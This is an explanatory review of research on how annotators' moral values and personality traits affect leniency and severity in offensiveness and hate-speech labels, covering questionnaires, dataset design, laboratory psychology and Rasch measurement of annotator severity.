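# How annotators' moral values and personality traits affect offensiveness labels

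## Offensiveness labels, leniency and the questionnaires used on annotators

An offensiveness label records a person's judgement of whether, or how strongly, a text offends. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train and test software that filters online comments and keeps chatbots from producing abuse. The annotators who assign the labels often disagree, and some seem to be more lenient than others. Researchers have begun to ask whether annotators' moral values and personality are part of the reason.

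Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, asked five American annotators to judge each of more than 10,000 tweets. One of their examples, slightly reworded to prevent tracing, is "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". Three annotators chose "not offensive" and two chose "offensive". Careful annotators could have reached either answer. The tweet combines violent wording with a named target, both of which the annotators' instructions mentioned in defining offensive language. But the word in brackets signals that the violence isn't literal, and a reader may see only ordinary contempt for a television channel.

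A single split like this reveals almost nothing about the five people. If the same two annotators kept choosing "offensive" where others did not, over hundreds of tweets, the cause would more likely be the annotators than the tweets. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a paper on hate speech detection, still listed how much personality drives such disagreement as an open question.

### How a dataset gets its labels

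Researchers rarely choose texts for annotation at random. Leonardelli and colleagues gathered tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, and ran five automatic classifiers over them. The classifiers agreed unanimously on about 92% of the tweets, but the researchers drew only a third of their sample from that group and took the rest from tweets on which the classifiers disagreed. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) picked half of their 4,554 social media comments because earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them. Such datasets contain far more borderline material than an ordinary comment section.

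Studies differ in the instructions and rating scales they give annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues gave annotators a definition of offensive language, told them to set aside their own opinions and politics, and had them choose between two labels, offensive or not. The D3CODE annotators used a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half of them received a definition and half relied on their own understanding, because instructions may affect what people consider offensive. They could also answer that they did not understand a message, and the researchers excluded those answers from their later analyses.

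Several people then label each text. Leonardelli and colleagues recruited their annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. D3CODE used 4,309 annotators in 21 countries, who labelled 40 comments each. Every comment received at least three labels from each of eight world regions, or at least 24 in total.

Most datasets reduce these labels to one by majority vote. In *SOLD* (2022), a collection of tweets in Sinhala, the label that two of three annotators chose became the "gold label", the answer that a classifier learns to reproduce. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes this practice as overruling disagreement. The Fox News tweet, for example, enters the dataset as "not offensive", and the two dissenting votes are dropped. Dissenting votes are often lost this way. All five annotators agreed on only about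 43% of the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, and they split three to two on about 28%.

Studying annotators requires a disaggregated dataset, one that keeps each annotator's own label. It must also show which labels came from the same person. Leonardelli and colleagues withheld annotators' identifiers to prevent profiling, so nobody can tell from their published data who labelled severely.

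Offensiveness labels were first used for content moderation, where a classifier learns from labelled comments and then flags new ones on a social media platform. Developers now use similar classifiers as safety filters for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators judge a chatbot's answers directly, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) analyse the D3CODE labels in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* and point out that all these uses rely on human judgement, and that developers have often treated annotators as interchangeable.

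### Leniency and severity

Leniency is an annotator's tendency to give fewer or lower offensiveness labels than others give to the same texts. Severity is the opposite tendency. Suppose five people label the same 40 comments. Four of them mark between 12 and 15 as offensive, and the fifth marks 5. The fifth is lenient, relative to those four; among a more easygoing group the same person might count as severe. The comparison has to involve the same texts, because an annotator who happened to draw mild comments would also hand out few offensive labels. (Where annotators see different texts, statistical models can estimate leniency from the overlaps.)

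An annotator can often disagree with the majority about particular texts without being lenient or severe. For example, they might go against the majority on ten comments, choosing "offensive" for five and "not offensive" for the other five.

Error is harder to separate, because it depends on there being a right answer. If annotators are labelling photographs as cats or dogs, a label that differs from the standard is a mistake. Sang and Stanton contrast such "objective" labelling with "subjective" tasks like judging whether a post is toxic, where people bring different assumptions to the same words. Many studies of subjective tasks still report "accuracy". In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) compared 109 annotators' labels with expert labels for misogynistic tweets. Two researchers had labelled the tweets separately,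 and a specialist in anti-discrimination and media law settled their disagreements. The team accepts that these expert labels are not the same as ground truth.

Accuracy of this kind also depends partly on how severe the annotator is. The experts marked 50 of the 140 tweets as hate speech and 90 as not, so an annotator who called every tweet hateful would score about 36%, while one who called none of them hateful would score about 64%.

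Careless annotators can also appear lenient, so researchers use hidden tests to screen them out. D3CODE included five plainly inoffensive comments and dropped anyone who failed one. This catches people who click at random, but not someone who chooses "not offensive at all" forty times without reading and so looks like the most lenient annotator in the study. Leonardelli and colleagues tested annotators on tweets that three linguists had labelled unanimously, and removed anyone who matched fewer than 70% of those labels. This rule could in principle remove an honest annotator with an unusually high or low threshold for offensiveness, although using unanimous cases makes that less likely.

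### Offensive, toxic and hateful

Studies differ in what they ask annotators to label. In the two datasets above, *offensive* means roughly rude, vulgar or hurtful language used to insult a person or group. Jigsaw, the Google unit whose comments D3CODE reuses, defines a *toxic* comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make somebody leave a discussion, so the annotator has to predict how other people will react.

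The label *hateful* usually requires an attack on people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sex. Under the guidelines in *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), which covers Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, a tweet is offensive if it insults or threatens an individual, and hateful if the insult or threat is based on religion, race, gender or political affiliation. "You're a bumbling fool" is therefore offensive but not hateful. Under other definitions, speech can be hateful without being rude. Hettiachchi and colleagues count "contemptuous speech" as hate, which would include a courteous paragraph arguing that women are inferior to men. Sang and Stanton collected 98 definitions of hate speech from academic papers, laws and platforms.

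The difference between hate speech and offensiveness matters when results conflict. *Who and What?* (2026), for instance, analyses a hate speech dataset alongside an offensiveness dataset. An annotator could be severe about swearing and lenient about polite bigotry, so a trait linked to severity in one kind of dataset may not be linked to it in the other.

### The questionnaires

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness (being kind, trusting and cooperative), conscientiousness, neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood) and openness (curiosity and imagination). The *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*, from John and Srivastava, measures them with 44 statements. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that they are someone who, for example, "is considerate and kind to almost everyone". Nine statements concern agreeableness.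 Four of these describe disagreeable behaviour, such as starting quarrels, and the scorer reverses the answers to them so that a 5 counts as a 1. This reduces the effect of a common habit of agreeing with everything. A person who answers 5 throughout gets an agreeableness score of about 3.2, near the middle of the scale.

Forty-four statements are a lot to add to a paid labelling task. A 10-item version, with two statements for each trait, takes about one minute, according to *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*. One of the two agreeableness statements in GESIS's *BFI-10 English Items* is "is generally trusting". But a single odd answer can change a two-item score a lot.

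Measuring moral values requires a separate questionnaire. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out Moral Foundations Theory in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere can draw on the same few kinds of moral concern, called foundations, but cultures and individuals weigh them differently. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality, because a person can want rewards to match effort and still want smaller gaps between rich and poor. They built the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) around the resulting six foundations.

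| Foundation | Concern | Sample statement from MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | Reward in line with merit or contribution | "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute." |
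| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | "Everyone should love their own community." |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and defence of tradition | "We all need to learn from our elders." |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

MFQ-2 has 36 statements, six for each foundation. Respondents rate how well each one describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six answers. None of the statements is reverse-scored, so someone who fully agrees with every statement scores 5 on all six foundations. One of the purity statements is about being upset when people use foul language, so some link between purity scores and judging swearing harshly is built into the measure.

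The Moral Identity Questionnaire, by Black and Reynolds, measures how much morality matters to a person, whatever their moral values are. Alabèrnia-Segura, Feixas and Gallardo-Pujol (2023), in *Moral Identity Questionnaire (MIQ)*, describe its 20 statements as two scales. Moral Self measures how important moral principles are to the person, with statements such as "I want other people to know they can rely on me". Moral Integrity measures how important it is to them to act on those principles. A devout traditionalist and a committed egalitarian could both score high on both scales while differing on nearly every foundation in MFQ-2.

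### Traits, values, attitudes and groups

Hettiachchi and colleagues asked the same annotators four kinds of question. The Big Five questionnaire measured *traits*, which are broad dispositions that hold across many situations. The Moral Identity Questionnaire measured *moral values*, a person's standards of right and wrong and how much those standards matter to them. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory measured an *attitude*, a view on a specific subject, in this case women. The annotators also reported *demographic* facts such as gender and income.

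The categories overlap somewhat. Hettiachchi and colleagues list political identity as a demographic attribute, though it is arguably closer to a set of attitudes. In practice, the categories differ in how directly they relate to the task. An annotator's view of women bears directly on whether a tweet about women looks hateful, whereas a trusting disposition would affect that judgment only through several intermediate steps.

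*MFTCXplain* (2025) and *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) both collected annotators' MFQ-2 scores, Big Five scores and demographic details for their hate speech datasets. But *MFTCXplain* had only one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English, and the 2026 dataset had two annotators in total. These are too few people to separate the influence of a trait from that of an annotator's other characteristics.

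### Three statistics

A *correlation coefficient* measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (a straight line in which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a straight line in which both rise). Suppose five annotators score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a questionnaire, and label 10%, 30%, 20%, 50% and 40% of the same comments as offensive. Higher scorers tend to be more severe, meaning they label more comments as offensive, but there are exceptions, and the correlation is 0.8. If scores and severity were unrelated in the wider population, a sample this small would still produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten. Researchers call that probability a p-value, and by convention treat a result as statistically significant when it is below 0.05.

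A *regression coefficient* is how much one quantity changes, on average, when another goes up by one unit. For the same five annotators it is 8, meaning that each extra point on the questionnaire goes with an average of 8 percentage points more offensive labels. If every annotator had given half as many offensive labels, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the regression coefficient would drop to 4. A strong correlation can therefore accompany a difference too small to matter in practice, and neither statistic can establish that the trait caused the labels.

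Both calculations treat each observation as independent, which fails when one person supplies 40 labels. Two annotators with 40 labels each produce 80 data points, but only two personalities, and a simple regression on the 80 labels would be far too confident. A *multilevel model* deals with this by giving each annotator and each text its own baseline. In its simplest form:

label = overall average + text baseline + annotator baseline + (coefficient × questionnaire score) + remainder

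Suppose the average label is 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a harsh comment has a text baseline of +1.0. An annotator has a personal baseline of −0.5 and scores one point above average on care, which has a coefficient of 0.2. The model then predicts a label of 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.9. If the annotator chose 2, the remainder is 0.1. The −0.5 is leniency that the care score does not account for. Davani and colleagues use a model of this kind, with a further level for the region where each annotator lives.

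## Why traits and values might change a label: theory and laboratory psychology

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself finishing her first marathon, and somebody comments, "Impressive, for a person your size." An annotator has to make several small judgements about this comment before choosing a label, and a stable trait could affect any of them. Psychologists have studied most of these judgements, though usually with students or office workers rather than annotators. Their results suggest which traits should matter, but they support opposite predictions about the effect of agreeableness.

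### From reading a text to choosing a label

The annotator first has to notice the insult. The comment contains no rude word, and someone reading quickly may take it as praise. Sang and Stanton borrow a distinction from research on content analysis between hidden meanings that readers can pick up from cues in the text, such as a marker of sarcasm, and those that readers have to supply from their own assumptions. Here the reader has to supply the idea that large people are bad at running.

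Personality seems to affect which features of a text bother people. In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email* (Boland and Queen, 2016), 83 people imagined that they needed a housemate and judged the writers of 12 short emails. Some emails contained typing errors such as "abuot", and others confused words like "your" and "you're". Both kinds of error lowered readers' opinions of the writer, by an amount that varied with the reader's personality but not with age or education. Spelling errors differ greatly from hate speech, however, and a reader can notice an error without minding it.

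Annotators may also consider the commenter's intention, since the commenter may have meant to be kind and put it badly. In *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, Sacchi and Dan-Glauser (2025) reviewed 15 studies of how these traits relate to the evaluations that lead to emotions. They expected agreeable people to blame others less, and they describe evidence that such people respond to hostile cues by bringing kinder thoughts to mind. How much the commenter's intention matters depends on how the label is defined. Ruscher (2024), in *Hate Speech*, notes that scholars have not settled whether hate speech requires an intent to harm. If the annotation instructions don't settle it either, each annotator has to decide alone.

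Annotators may also differ in how much harm they feel the comment does. One who imagines the runner's embarrassment will probably judge it more harshly than one who looks only at the wording. Small details of the situation can also affect the judgment. Sang and Stanton cite an experiment by Gloria Cowan and Cyndi Hodge in which participants found public hate speech more offensive when the target argued back, but private hate speech more offensive when the target stayed silent. An annotator who sees only a single comment usually has to guess at such details.

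Two annotators can agree about all of this and still choose different labels. Both might privately rate the comment's hurtfulness at 4 out of 10, but one calls a text offensive from 3 upwards and the other only from 6. This threshold probably depends in part on how a person weighs free speech against harm. In *Hate Speech and Constitutional Protection*, Cowan, Resendez and colleagues (2002) assumed that most people value both free speech and protection from harm, and tested whether drawing attention to one would change people's attitudes. Different thresholds affect only the texts that fall between them, so both annotators would still label a death threat offensive and a remark about the weather inoffensive. If traits work mainly through thresholds, their effects should be largest on borderline texts, which researchers often over-sample.

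Finally, labels depend on the instructions. If these define hate speech as an attack on someone's race, religion or sex, a comment about body size doesn't qualify, however cruel it is. A careful annotator will leave it unmarked, but a less careful one may judge it by how it feels. Even a clear definition has a limited effect. Sang and Stanton describe a study by Ross and colleagues in which seeing Twitter's definition of hateful conduct brought annotators' judgments only partly into line with it. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.29, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

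*Personality and rater bias*, a commentary on job appraisals, argues that personality also affects how much people gain from training meant to make their ratings less biased. Conscientiousness is the obvious trait to consider, because conscientious annotators should follow instructions more carefully. They should mark more texts as hate speech than others do when the definition they are given is broader than most people's own, and fewer when it is narrower, because following instructions carefully doesn't make anyone lenient or severe in general.

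### Agreeableness as a source of leniency

Most of the evidence that agreeable people judge leniently comes from performance appraisals, in which a lenient rater gives higher marks than the work deserves. In *Conscientiousness and agreeableness as predictors of rating leniency* (Bernardin, Cooke and Villanova, 2000), 111 students evaluated their peers. The more agreeable students gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.33) and the more conscientious ones gave lower ratings (−0.37). Students high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness gave higher ratings, on average, than the rest. Both correlations are moderate. Agreeableness alone accounts for about 11% of the variation in how high the students' ratings were, and conscientiousness alone for about 14%.

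The students were judging people they presumably knew and would see again, so giving a low mark could have had consequences for them. Annotators never meet the people whose tweets they label, and those people never learn what the labels were. Whether the result applies to annotation depends on why agreeable people are lenient.

Randall and Sharples, in *The impact of rater agreeableness and rating context*, favour conflict avoidance as the explanation for agreeable raters' higher scores. They gave 230 British government employees a written report describing a manager's poor performance and asked them to score it from 1 to 9 on three competencies. In the six experimental groups (210 people), participants met the supposed manager, an actor, and expected to give him feedback face to face. Some also expected to work with him later, and some read a self-assessment in which he rated himself far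 too highly. Agreeable participants gave higher scores throughout. Agreeableness accounted for about 39% of the variation in total scores that the other factors did not explain. In a control group that expected no meeting, agreeableness was not significantly related to the scores.

The control group had only 20 people, so that result is weak evidence that agreeable annotators, who also expect no meeting, would be no more lenient than anyone else. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a link as strong as the one Bernardin and colleagues found would usually go undetected. The control group also saw no self-assessment, which makes the groups harder to compare.

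The leniency was also modest in absolute terms. In one condition, highly agreeable participants gave an average total of 7.6 and moderately agreeable ones 6.0, on a scale from 3 to 27. Both groups recognised that the work was bad. By analogy, an agreeable annotator might call a vicious comment "very offensive" instead of "extremely offensive", which would make no difference in a dataset with only two labels.

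Some evidence suggests that conflict avoidance is not the whole explanation. Cheng, Hui and Cascio (2017), in *Leniency Bias in Performance Ratings*, studied 74 employees of a Hong Kong estate agency who rated one another at a workshop. The organisers promised that colleagues would receive only combined, anonymous ratings and that the employer would receive nothing. Agreeable and extraverted employees still gave higher ratings. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the answers to the agreeableness questionnaire were not very consistent with one another. But it fits the idea that agreeable people think better of others even when nobody can hold a low rating against them. An annotator working alone could likewise read a writer's intention charitably.

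### Agreeableness as a source of severity

Someone rating an employee's performance has only the employee to be kind to, but an annotator labeling a hateful comment has both the writer and the target to consider, and being generous to one may mean being unkind to the other.

Cowan and Khatchadourian (2003) studied whether empathy, among other characteristics, helps explain why men and women differ in their attitudes to hate speech and free speech. According to Sang and Stanton's summary, people with more empathy saw hate speech as more harmful. Annotators who perceive more harm have a reason to choose a more severe label, and there is some sign that they do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that empathetic and altruistic annotators rated anti-Black posts as more offensive.

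Empathy and agreeableness are different traits. The questionnaire for agreeableness covers trust and cooperation as well as kindness, so a person who feels a stranger's distress keenly can still score low by being suspicious and quarrelsome. The argument that agreeable annotators label more severely therefore depends on their sympathising with the target, which research on emotion partly supports. The systematic review *Individual differences in emotional reactivity* reports that agreeable people feel care more often and anger less often. In an annotation task, care for the target would make labels more severe, but a lack of anger at the writer would make them more lenient. One study reviewed by Sacchi and Dan-Glauser gave 190 people unpleasant scenarios from real life. More conscientious and agreeable participants found the scenarios more unpleasant, and this was associated with more worry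 and sadness.

Both predictions could be true of the same person. An agreeable annotator might excuse a stranger for swearing about a late train, which hurts nobody, but judge an insult to a disabled child harshly. In a dataset with both kinds of text, the two tendencies could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between agreeableness and offensiveness labels. A null result for agreeableness is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers separate texts with an identifiable victim from texts without one.

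### What each moral foundation predicts

Moral Foundations Theory helps predict which texts people will disagree about, because each foundation concerns a particular kind of wrong. The examples below are invented, and the predictions are inferences from the theory.

*Care* concerns suffering, so annotators who score high on it should judge a text more harshly when it could hurt someone. "Nobody would notice if you disappeared" contains no slur or swear word, but it could badly hurt the person who receives it. High care scores should make little difference to the label for "This printer is a piece of shit".

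*Purity* gives almost the reverse pattern. An annotator who values decency and self-restraint may object to the printer comment simply because it is obscene, and Sap and colleagues found that people with traditional attitudes rated vulgar posts as more toxic. Purity also concerns degradation, as in "Those people live like rats and spread disease". Both care and purity should lead annotators to judge a text like this severely, so we can't tell from their labels which value influenced them.

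*Authority* should matter for insults to institutions and people in positions of respect, such as "Judges are clowns in fancy dress". *Loyalty* should matter when the text insults the annotator's own group. An American who scores high on loyalty might find "Americans are too stupid to find their own country on a map" offensive. The same person has no such reason to object to the same sentence about the French, and could even enjoy it. A loyalty score therefore does little to predict labels unless researchers also know which groups the annotator belongs to.

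Annotators who value *equality* could rate texts that rank one group below another as more offensive, although many of the equality questions in MFT's questionnaire are about income, which is a different issue. *Proportionality* has no clear implication for offensiveness.

The main objection to these predictions is that the foundations may not be separate. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that people condemn an act when they perceive someone harming a victim, and that this is as true of violations of purity and loyalty as of violations of care. On their view, an annotator who objects to swearing believes that it harms somebody, perhaps children or society at large. People would then differ in where they see harm, and the six foundations would be names for types of perceived harm.

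Jonathan Haidt and other defenders of the theory reply that this stretches "harm" to cover anything a person dislikes. They also cite experiments in which many participants condemned disgusting or disrespectful acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, while accepting that nobody was hurt.

Researchers could help to test this by asking annotators to rate how harmful each text is as well as how offensive. If people with higher purity scores still rated swearing as more offensive than others who saw equal harm in it, that would favour separate foundations. If purity made no difference once perceived harm was equal, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who already find a text disgusting may look for a victim to justify their reaction. The dispute matters less for predicting labels than for moral psychology, because purity scores could predict who will object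 to obscenity on either account.

### When the effect depends on the target

The loyalty example suggests that one characteristic could make an annotator lenient about some targets and strict about others. The best evidence for this pattern comes from research on racial prejudice, which is an attitude rather than a broad trait.

Roussos and Dovidio (2018) studied how people judge hateful acts against Black and White targets. According to Sang and Stanton's summary, people with more anti-Black prejudice were more likely to defend hate speech against Black people as free speech, and less likely to see it as a hate crime. People low in prejudice considered the act less protected by free speech, and more clearly a hate crime, when the target was Black than when the target was White.

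*Freedom of Racist Speech* (White and Crandall, 2017) tested whether prejudiced people value free speech more in general or defend it selectively. In the study, 251 American participants read about a man fired for a Facebook post. Half read a post attacking Black protesters as "looters and thugs", and the other half read a nearly identical one attacking the police as "racists and pigs". Participants then rated how far the firing violated the man's right to free speech. When the post was about Black people, ratings were 0.93 points higher for each standard deviation of prejudice (roughly the difference between an average person and one more prejudiced than five people in six). When it was about the police, prejudice made no detectable difference. This suggests selective defense, because a general commitment to free speech would have applied to both posts.

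The participants were judging a punishment, and someone can find a post disgusting but still oppose firing the person who wrote it. The experiment therefore bears more directly on the threshold for condemning than on perceived offensiveness. *White College Students' Racial Prejudice and Perceptions of Racial Hate Crime* (Woo, Pitner and Wilson, 2021) examined a decision closer to labelling, though its 581 students judged assaults rather than texts. More prejudiced students were more likely to see an assault as a hate crime when the victim was White, and less likely when the victim was Black.

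A reversal like this may not show up in an annotator's overall rate of offensive labels. For example, two annotators might each label 20 posts attacking White people and 20 attacking Black people. One marks 10 of the posts attacking White people and 4 of those attacking Black people as offensive, and the other marks 4 and 10. Both mark 14 of the 40 posts, so they look equally lenient, even though they disagree about at least 12.

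### Predictions for the labelling evidence

Each of these ideas implies a pattern that researchers could find, or fail to find, in annotators' labels.

| Characteristic | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, through charity to the writer | Fewer or lower offensiveness labels, especially where the intention is unclear | No leniency even on ambiguous texts without a victim |
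| Agreeableness, through sympathy with the target | More severe labels for texts with an identifiable victim | The same labels as other annotators on those texts |
| Conscientiousness | Labels closer to the written definition | A constant shift towards leniency or severity, whatever the definition |
| Care | Severity about texts that could hurt someone | An equal effect on swearing with no target |
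| Purity | Severity about obscenity and degradation | No effect once researchers drop the questionnaire's statement about foul language |
| Authority | Severity about insults to institutions and respected figures | An equal effect on insults to people without authority |
| Loyalty | Severity about insults to the annotator's own group | An equal effect on insults to other groups |
| Prejudice against a group | Leniency about attacks on that group | Equal leniency about attacks on every group |
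| Any trait that shifts the threshold | Larger differences on borderline texts | Equal differences on borderline and extreme texts |

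## Measuring leniency from the labels themselves

To study which traits make annotators lenient, researchers first need a measure of leniency. The simplest one that uses only the labels is the share of texts each annotator marks. In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement among the three was 39%, compared with 62% in the previous round, when all three annotators had experience of the task. The new annotator was clearly more severe than the others, but inexperience could explain this as easily as moral values.

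In a large dataset, however, annotators usually label different texts, so their raw percentages aren't comparable. Examiners have the same problem when pupils take different exams, and researchers have borrowed their solution.

### The Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in which a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on two numbers, the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. For offensiveness labels, the two numbers are the text's offensiveness and the annotator's severity:

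log-odds of an "offensive" label = text's offensiveness + annotator's severity

The odds are the probability that the annotator chooses "offensive" divided by the probability that they don't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Suppose a text has an offensiveness of 0.5. For an annotator with a severity of +1, the log-odds are 1.5 and the probability of an "offensive" label is about 0.82. For an annotator with a severity of −1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is about 0.38. The same two people differ much less on texts that are very mild or very extreme:

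| Text's offensiveness | Annotator with severity +1 | Annotator with severity −1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (mild) | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 0.5 (borderline) | 82% | 38% | 44 points |
| 4 (extreme) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

Nobody observes severity directly, so software estimates it from the labels. It can separate the annotator from the text by comparing people who labeled the same texts. Suppose Anna and Ben label the same 200 texts and disagree about 40 of them. Anna alone marks 30 of the 40 as offensive, and Ben alone marks the other 10. A text's offensiveness raises or lowers both annotators' log-odds equally, so it cancels out when we compare them, and the odds of 30 to 10 depend only on the difference between their severities. The natural logarithm of 30/10 is about 1.1, so Anna is about 1.1 units more severe than Ben.

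If Ben and Chloe both labeled some other texts, and Ben is 0.5 units more severe than Chloe, then Anna is about 1.6 units more severe than Chloe, even if Anna and Chloe never saw the same text. Chains like this let researchers compare thousands of annotators. Without a chain between two groups of annotators, researchers can't tell from the model whether one group is more severe or just had more offensive texts.

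Only differences between annotators are meaningful on this scale. Adding 1 to every annotator's severity and subtracting 1 from every text's offensiveness would leave the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to choose a zero point, such as the average annotator. They therefore can't use the model to detect leniency shared by an entire pool of annotators.

The model also assumes that all annotators would rank the texts in the same order, from least to most offensive, and differ only in where they draw the line. This fails if Anna thinks swearing is worse than polite bigotry and Ben thinks the opposite. Many statisticians would then make the model more flexible, but researchers in the Rasch tradition keep it fixed. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that these researchers treat a poor fit as information about the annotators, the questions or the concept being measured.

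### Adding the difficulty of each question

A single yes-or-no label carries little information about the text or the annotator. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits hate speech into ten questions, or items. Most are about the group that a comment targets, and most have five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

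| Item | What the annotator judges | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative the comment is | −2.62 |
| Respect | How disrespectful it is | −2.26 |
| Attack or defend | Whether it attacks the group | −1.10 |
| Insult | Whether it insults the group | −0.94 |
| Status | Whether it presents the group as inferior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanise | Whether it dehumanises the group, for example by comparing it to an animal | 0.61 |
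| Humiliate | Whether it humiliates the group | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Whether it fits a written definition of hate speech | 0.86 |
| Violence | Whether it calls for violence against the group | 2.22 |
| Genocide | Whether it calls for killing many of the group's members | 3.11 |

An item is "difficult" if a comment has to be very hateful before annotators choose the more hateful answers. Many comments are negative, but few call for genocide. The many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre developed in the 1980s for judged performances, adds this difficulty to the equation:

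log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring answers = comment's hatefulness + annotator's severity − item's difficulty − difficulty of that step

The last term allows the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to be harder than the step from "neutral" to "agree". Suppose, for simplicity, that the items are yes-or-no questions with no such steps, and that a comment has a hatefulness of 1. An annotator with a severity of +1 has an 80% chance of saying that the comment dehumanises its target and a 45% chance of saying that it calls for violence. The chances are 35% and 10% for an annotator with a severity of −1.

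Kennedy and colleagues subtract the annotator's term instead of adding it, so a high "severity" score in their results means that the annotator is lenient.

### The Measuring Hate Speech project

Kennedy and colleagues used these items to build a dataset at the University of California, Berkeley. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labeled by 11,143 annotators in the United States (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). Hate speech makes up perhaps 1% of online comments, so the team used automatic predictions to pick far more hateful and supportive comments than a random sample would contain.

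With so many comments, two random annotators would almost never share one, so the team planned the overlaps. Each annotator labelled 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments in groups of four, with each group going to four different annotators. The other six came from a reference set of 70 comments, chosen to range from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Annotators rated each reference comment between 500 and 1,200 times. Kennedy and colleagues then checked that these overlaps joined all the annotators and comments into one network, and found that no two were more than six links apart. The design also ensured that every annotator saw comments from across the range, so nobody's severity estimate depended on a batch of extreme comments.

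The team excluded 31.6% of the annotators before making its final estimates. Some had answered too fast or connected from outside the country. Others had given answers that were much more random than the model predicts, or much less random, such as choosing the same option repeatedly. Annotators could also skip most of the items by saying that a comment was not about any identity group. One cluster of annotators found a group in only about 1 of their 26 comments, although at least six comments in each batch were about an identity group. The team dropped anyone who found a group in fewer than 20% of comments. These annotators would have been hard to distinguish from very lenient ones.

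The team also excluded annotators with extreme severity, some of whom may have been sincere.

### What a reliability of 0.94 means

Among the annotators who remained, the "rater separation reliability" was 0.94. This statistic compares the variation in annotators' estimated severities with the part of that variation that comes from measurement error:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − variance due to error) / variance of the estimates

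The value ranges from 0, if the apparent differences between annotators were all noise, to 1, if none of them were. A value of 0.94 means that measurement error accounts for about 6% of the variance, and that real differences in severity are typically about four times as large as that error. This is strong evidence that some people labelled more severely than others, beyond what chance or an unlucky batch of comments would produce.

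The figure is a separation reliability, not 94% agreement. Sachdeva and colleagues report that annotators agreed poorly, with chance-corrected agreement below 0.5 on every item. Both results can hold because an annotator who always answers one step higher than another disagrees with them every time, but by a consistent amount. A high separation reliability also doesn't mean that the differences are large, because researchers can reliably detect small ones with enough answers from each person.

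The figure may also be somewhat too high. Each annotator gave up to 260 answers, but in sets of up to ten about the same comment, and someone offended by a comment will probably rate it higher on several items at once. Ten such answers contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate needs refining, and propose measuring reliability more accurately with a "rater bundle model", a type of Rasch model for ratings that are not independent. This correction probably would not remove the differences altogether.

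A more serious limitation is that each annotator labeled only one batch of comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. Someone who was in a bad mood or interpreted "insulting" unusually broadly would still receive a precise severity estimate. Reliability within one sitting doesn't show whether the same person would be severe a month later, as we would expect if a stable trait were responsible.

### The same annotators a few weeks later

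In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to each label 96 texts as hateful or not, half in German and half in English. The annotators labelled the texts again two to eight weeks later, with half in the same language as before and half in translation. The researchers analysed the 22 people who passed all the attention checks.

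On average, these annotators gave a text the same label 74.5% of the time when they labelled it again. Corrected for chance, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.49, compared with 0.29 for their agreement with one another. Annotators therefore had individual tendencies that lasted for weeks, but some of the apparent disagreement between them must come from each person's own inconsistency. The majority vote was more stable, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts.

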